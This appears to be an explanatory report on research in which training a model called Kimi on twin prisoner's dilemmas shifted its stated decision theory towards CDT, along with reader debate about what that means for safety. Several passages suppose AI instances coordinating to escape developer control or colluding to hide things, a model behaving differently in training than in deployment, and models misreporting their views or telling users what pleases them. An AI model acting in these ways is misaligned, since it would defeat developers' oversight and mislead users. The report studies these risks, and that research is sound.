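Before and after training, the researchers asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, leaving it free to name any theory. After training, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as before. When it named something else, it mostly named functional or updateless decision theory and seldom EDT.

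They also used DTBench, the Decision Theory Benchmark, which Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to Epoch AI, it consists of 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 are capability questions with objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends in some situation. A second expert checked every answer, and random guessing scores 40%. The other 130 questions ask for the model's own attitude, for example whether it would take one box. The benchmark classifies each attitude answer as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. It doesn't separate EDT from functional decision theory, which recommends the same answer as EDT to most of the questions.

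On the attitude questions, 24 of Kimi's answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a shift towards CDT this lopsided would happen by chance about five times in a million. The net shift was about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. One more answer moved from agreeing with neither to agreeing only with CDT.

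The researchers call this a change of view even on abstract questions, but the benchmark is only weak evidence for that. Of the 24 answers that moved towards CDT, 3 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies, 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties and 3 were about *stag hunts*, games in which cooperating pays best but only if the other player cooperates too. Only 3 were abstract, and both answers that moved towards EDT were also abstract. The benchmark does show that the change spread from copies to predictors. Answers to the open-ended question about which theory is correct are better evidence about abstract views.

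Further questions gave a mixed picture. Several mention LessWrong, an internet forum whose users mostly favour taking one box:

| Question and answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Is it irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma? Yes | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Does LessWrong recommend irrational behaviour in the twin prisoner's dilemma? Yes | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Given that LessWrong users favour one box nine to one, EDT or CDT? CDT | 118 of 997 | 253 of 998 |
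| Are LessWrong users systematically overconfident? Yes | 80 of 100 | 58 of 100 |

The first two rows are inconsistent with each other, since LessWrong users generally recommend cooperating with a twin. When the question mentioned the forum, Kimi reasoned its way back to the view that cooperation is rational. The training had changed Kimi's default answer, but Kimi could still produce the opposing argument and adopt its conclusion.

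Training probably didn't make Kimi hostile to LessWrong. The researchers had wondered whether it did because, in an earlier trial run, Kimi dismissed the forum's users as amateurs while arguing for CDT. But just over half of the untrained model's answers in favour of CDT contained a hostile remark about LessWrong, compared with just over a third after training. Training also hardly reduced Kimi's understanding of decision theory, as it still answered almost 90% of the capability questions correctly.

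### Whether Kimi learned causal decision theory

An EDT agent that knows its own policy also defects against a copy that draws its action separately, as in the tickle defence. One commenter on the post argues on these grounds that a common training algorithm produces EDT agents that know their own policies, while another says it produces CDT agents. They agree about what the agents would do in the training games, so Kimi's defections can't show which of them is right.

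Kimi's reasoning and answers count against the self-knowledge explanation. The sample from step 70 never argued that Kimi already knew how often it cooperates, and Kimi would have had trouble knowing this. The researchers compare the problem to guessing how often you play paper in rock-paper-scissors. Not knowing its own policy wouldn't clearly favour cooperating, either. The *Jeffreys prior* is a standard description of ignorance that puts more weight on cooperation rates near 0 and 1 than a uniform belief does. Under this prior, r is exactly 1/2 and EDT is indifferent. A model that had only learned more about its own policy would also have no reason to start naming CDT as the correct theory.

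Some readers who favour functional decision theory think that an agent following it should also defect under this scoring. They don't explain why, but a possible reason is that the reinforcements in a group add up to zero once the researchers subtract the mean. A group that always cooperates therefore gets no more reinforcement than one that always defects, so a model that wanted its answers reinforced would gain nothing from mutual cooperation. However, the prompts didn't describe this scoring. They described a game against one copy, in which mutual cooperation earns 1 point and mutual defection earns none. One reader proposed explaining the full scoring in the prompt and training again, to see whether Kimi's stated views still shift when it has another reason to defect.

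One of the readers who think functional decision theory recommends defecting still finds the shift towards CDT unsurprising, because CDT offers the simplest argument for defecting and people who write about these games associate it with defection. If so, the training may have taught Kimi little about how to decide and mainly strengthened an association it already had. The researchers don't describe a comparison run in which Kimi learned to defect against strangers. Such a run would show whether the shift depends on playing copies or would result from any training that rewards textbook game theory.

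A model's stated views may also reflect a persona or a guess about the user. One commenter points out that a language model can imitate supporters of any decision theory. People who bring up functional decision theory tend to like it, so a model may endorse it because they are likely to approve. This fits the finding that mentioning LessWrong changed Kimi's answer. It is also a good reason not to read much into the results for two other models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. But it doesn't explain the effect of training, because Kimi received the same questions before and after. Training might have changed which persona Kimi adopts by default, but that would still change what it tells users and perhaps how it acts.

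A model's behaviour could also differ from its stated views. Mallen's argument is about *reward-seekers*, models whose goal is to get reward in the current episode (one complete run of a training task). If a reward-seeker gave up reward to help copies in other episodes, it would score lower, and training would remove the habit. A reward-seeker also wouldn't pretend to follow CDT to protect some other theory, since its goal doesn't extend beyond the episode. Mallen therefore expects reward-seekers to act on CDT outside training too, but not necessarily to defend it in philosophical discussions, where they might expect a reward for endorsing EDT. They might also abandon CDT after long reflection.

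The commenter on Redwood Research's blog doubts even the prediction about behaviour. A model that understands its situation could reason that its actions carry no evidence about the environment in training but do in deployment. It would then defect in training and cooperate in deployment. The Kimi experiment can't test this because, outside the training games, it measured only answers to questions.

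### What happens in ordinary training

Newer models seem to favour CDT less, which suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't generally push models towards it. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT. A commenter on the Kimi post concludes that either companies' training doesn't reward causal behaviour, or the behaviour doesn't carry over into stated views, or models misreport their views. Someone who helped develop DTBench replied that companies probably don't do much relevant training yet.

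The training that companies do may reward cooperation instead of defection. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* says that developers train models to coordinate on coding projects too large for a single agent. If all the agents on a project receive the same reward, none gains by defecting.

Whether this would push a model towards EDT probably depends on what the prompt says. If the prompt explains that the agents share a payoff, CDT is enough to justify cooperating, as Mallen pointed out. If the prompt instead gives the individual payoffs of the points game, while the developer secretly reinforces answers by the pair's total, cooperating answers would score higher. Many of them would contain superrational reasoning, which training would then reinforce. One reader expects this effect because the main reasons a model knows for cooperating with a twin come from the theories that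 compete with CDT. Running the 32 Kimi prompts with a team reward would test this directly, although on the 10-point prompts the pair scores highest when exactly one agent defects.

The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They chose a very simple environment so that the effect would be easy to observe, and they think companies are very unlikely to train models on games so close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. In more general multi-agent training, the pressure towards CDT may be weaker and noisier, but there may be far more of it. Developers might also be able to override this pressure easily by training for the decision theory they want. The researchers have no good estimate of the effect's size in real training.

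The researchers propose a contest in which one team would build realistic training that reliably makes models favour CDT, and another would look for defences. For example, the defenders could teach the model to choose the policy it would want every instance in its situation to follow. The researchers say this would defeat their own training, because Kimi would always cooperate and leave no defections to reinforce. That is true of the 16 prompts that give a lone defector 2 points. On the other 16, a model should want all its instances to defect 44% of the time, unless it considers only policies without randomness.

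The researchers foresee this problem in general. They note that the attackers could raise the lone defector's payoff to 4 points, so that the best shared policy would be to cooperate 75% of the time. A model that can't randomise reliably would drift away from that rate, and training would keep reinforcing its defections until it always defected. The defenders could respond by giving the model a random number generator.

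They could also try *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training to do what they don't want it to learn. If the prompt asks Kimi to reason by CDT, training may strengthen the link between that instruction and defecting, and the habit may disappear when the instruction is removed. Mallen thinks general instructions can work in this kind of training because the model's unwanted behaviour probably came from the instruction. But the instruction could make a model defect when it otherwise never would have, and some of that habit could remain after the instruction is removed.

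### Which disposition is safer

People who worry about models conspiring against their developers may welcome CDT. Suppose many instances of a model could escape control only if all of them acted at once, and they can't communicate. An instance that follows EDT may treat its own decision to act as evidence that the others will act too, while an instance that follows CDT doesn't have this reason to take the risk. The researchers accept that some takeover strategies might be harder for hostile models that followed CDT. One commenter calls the pressure towards CDT one of the few features of reinforcement learning that make people safer by default.

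The researchers also warn that CDT doesn't recognise some forms of cooperation that may be crucial for avoiding the worst outcomes and reaching the best. In the nearer term, they say, instances that follow CDT may be more likely to fight turf wars with one another, which could destabilise a company's internal security. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* quotes a further concern from a funding proposal linked to Redwood Research, that other agents might exploit a model that follows CDT through a series of deals, until the model no longer serves its developer's goals.

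Companies have their own reasons to want copies that work well together, so they may correct the problem without thinking about decision theory. One commenter expects this to produce only what philosophers call *son-of-CDT*, the decision procedure an agent following CDT would choose if it could rewrite itself. That agent would rewrite itself to cooperate with copies made afterward, because the rewrite would cause them to cooperate too. It would gain nothing by cooperating with agents that already resembled it, since the rewrite can't affect them.

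CDT is also a limited safeguard against collusion. Copies that follow it can still cooperate through reciprocity or for a shared reward, whether they are sharing work or hiding something from their developer. It protects best when the copies have conflicting interests, can't communicate and have only one chance to act.
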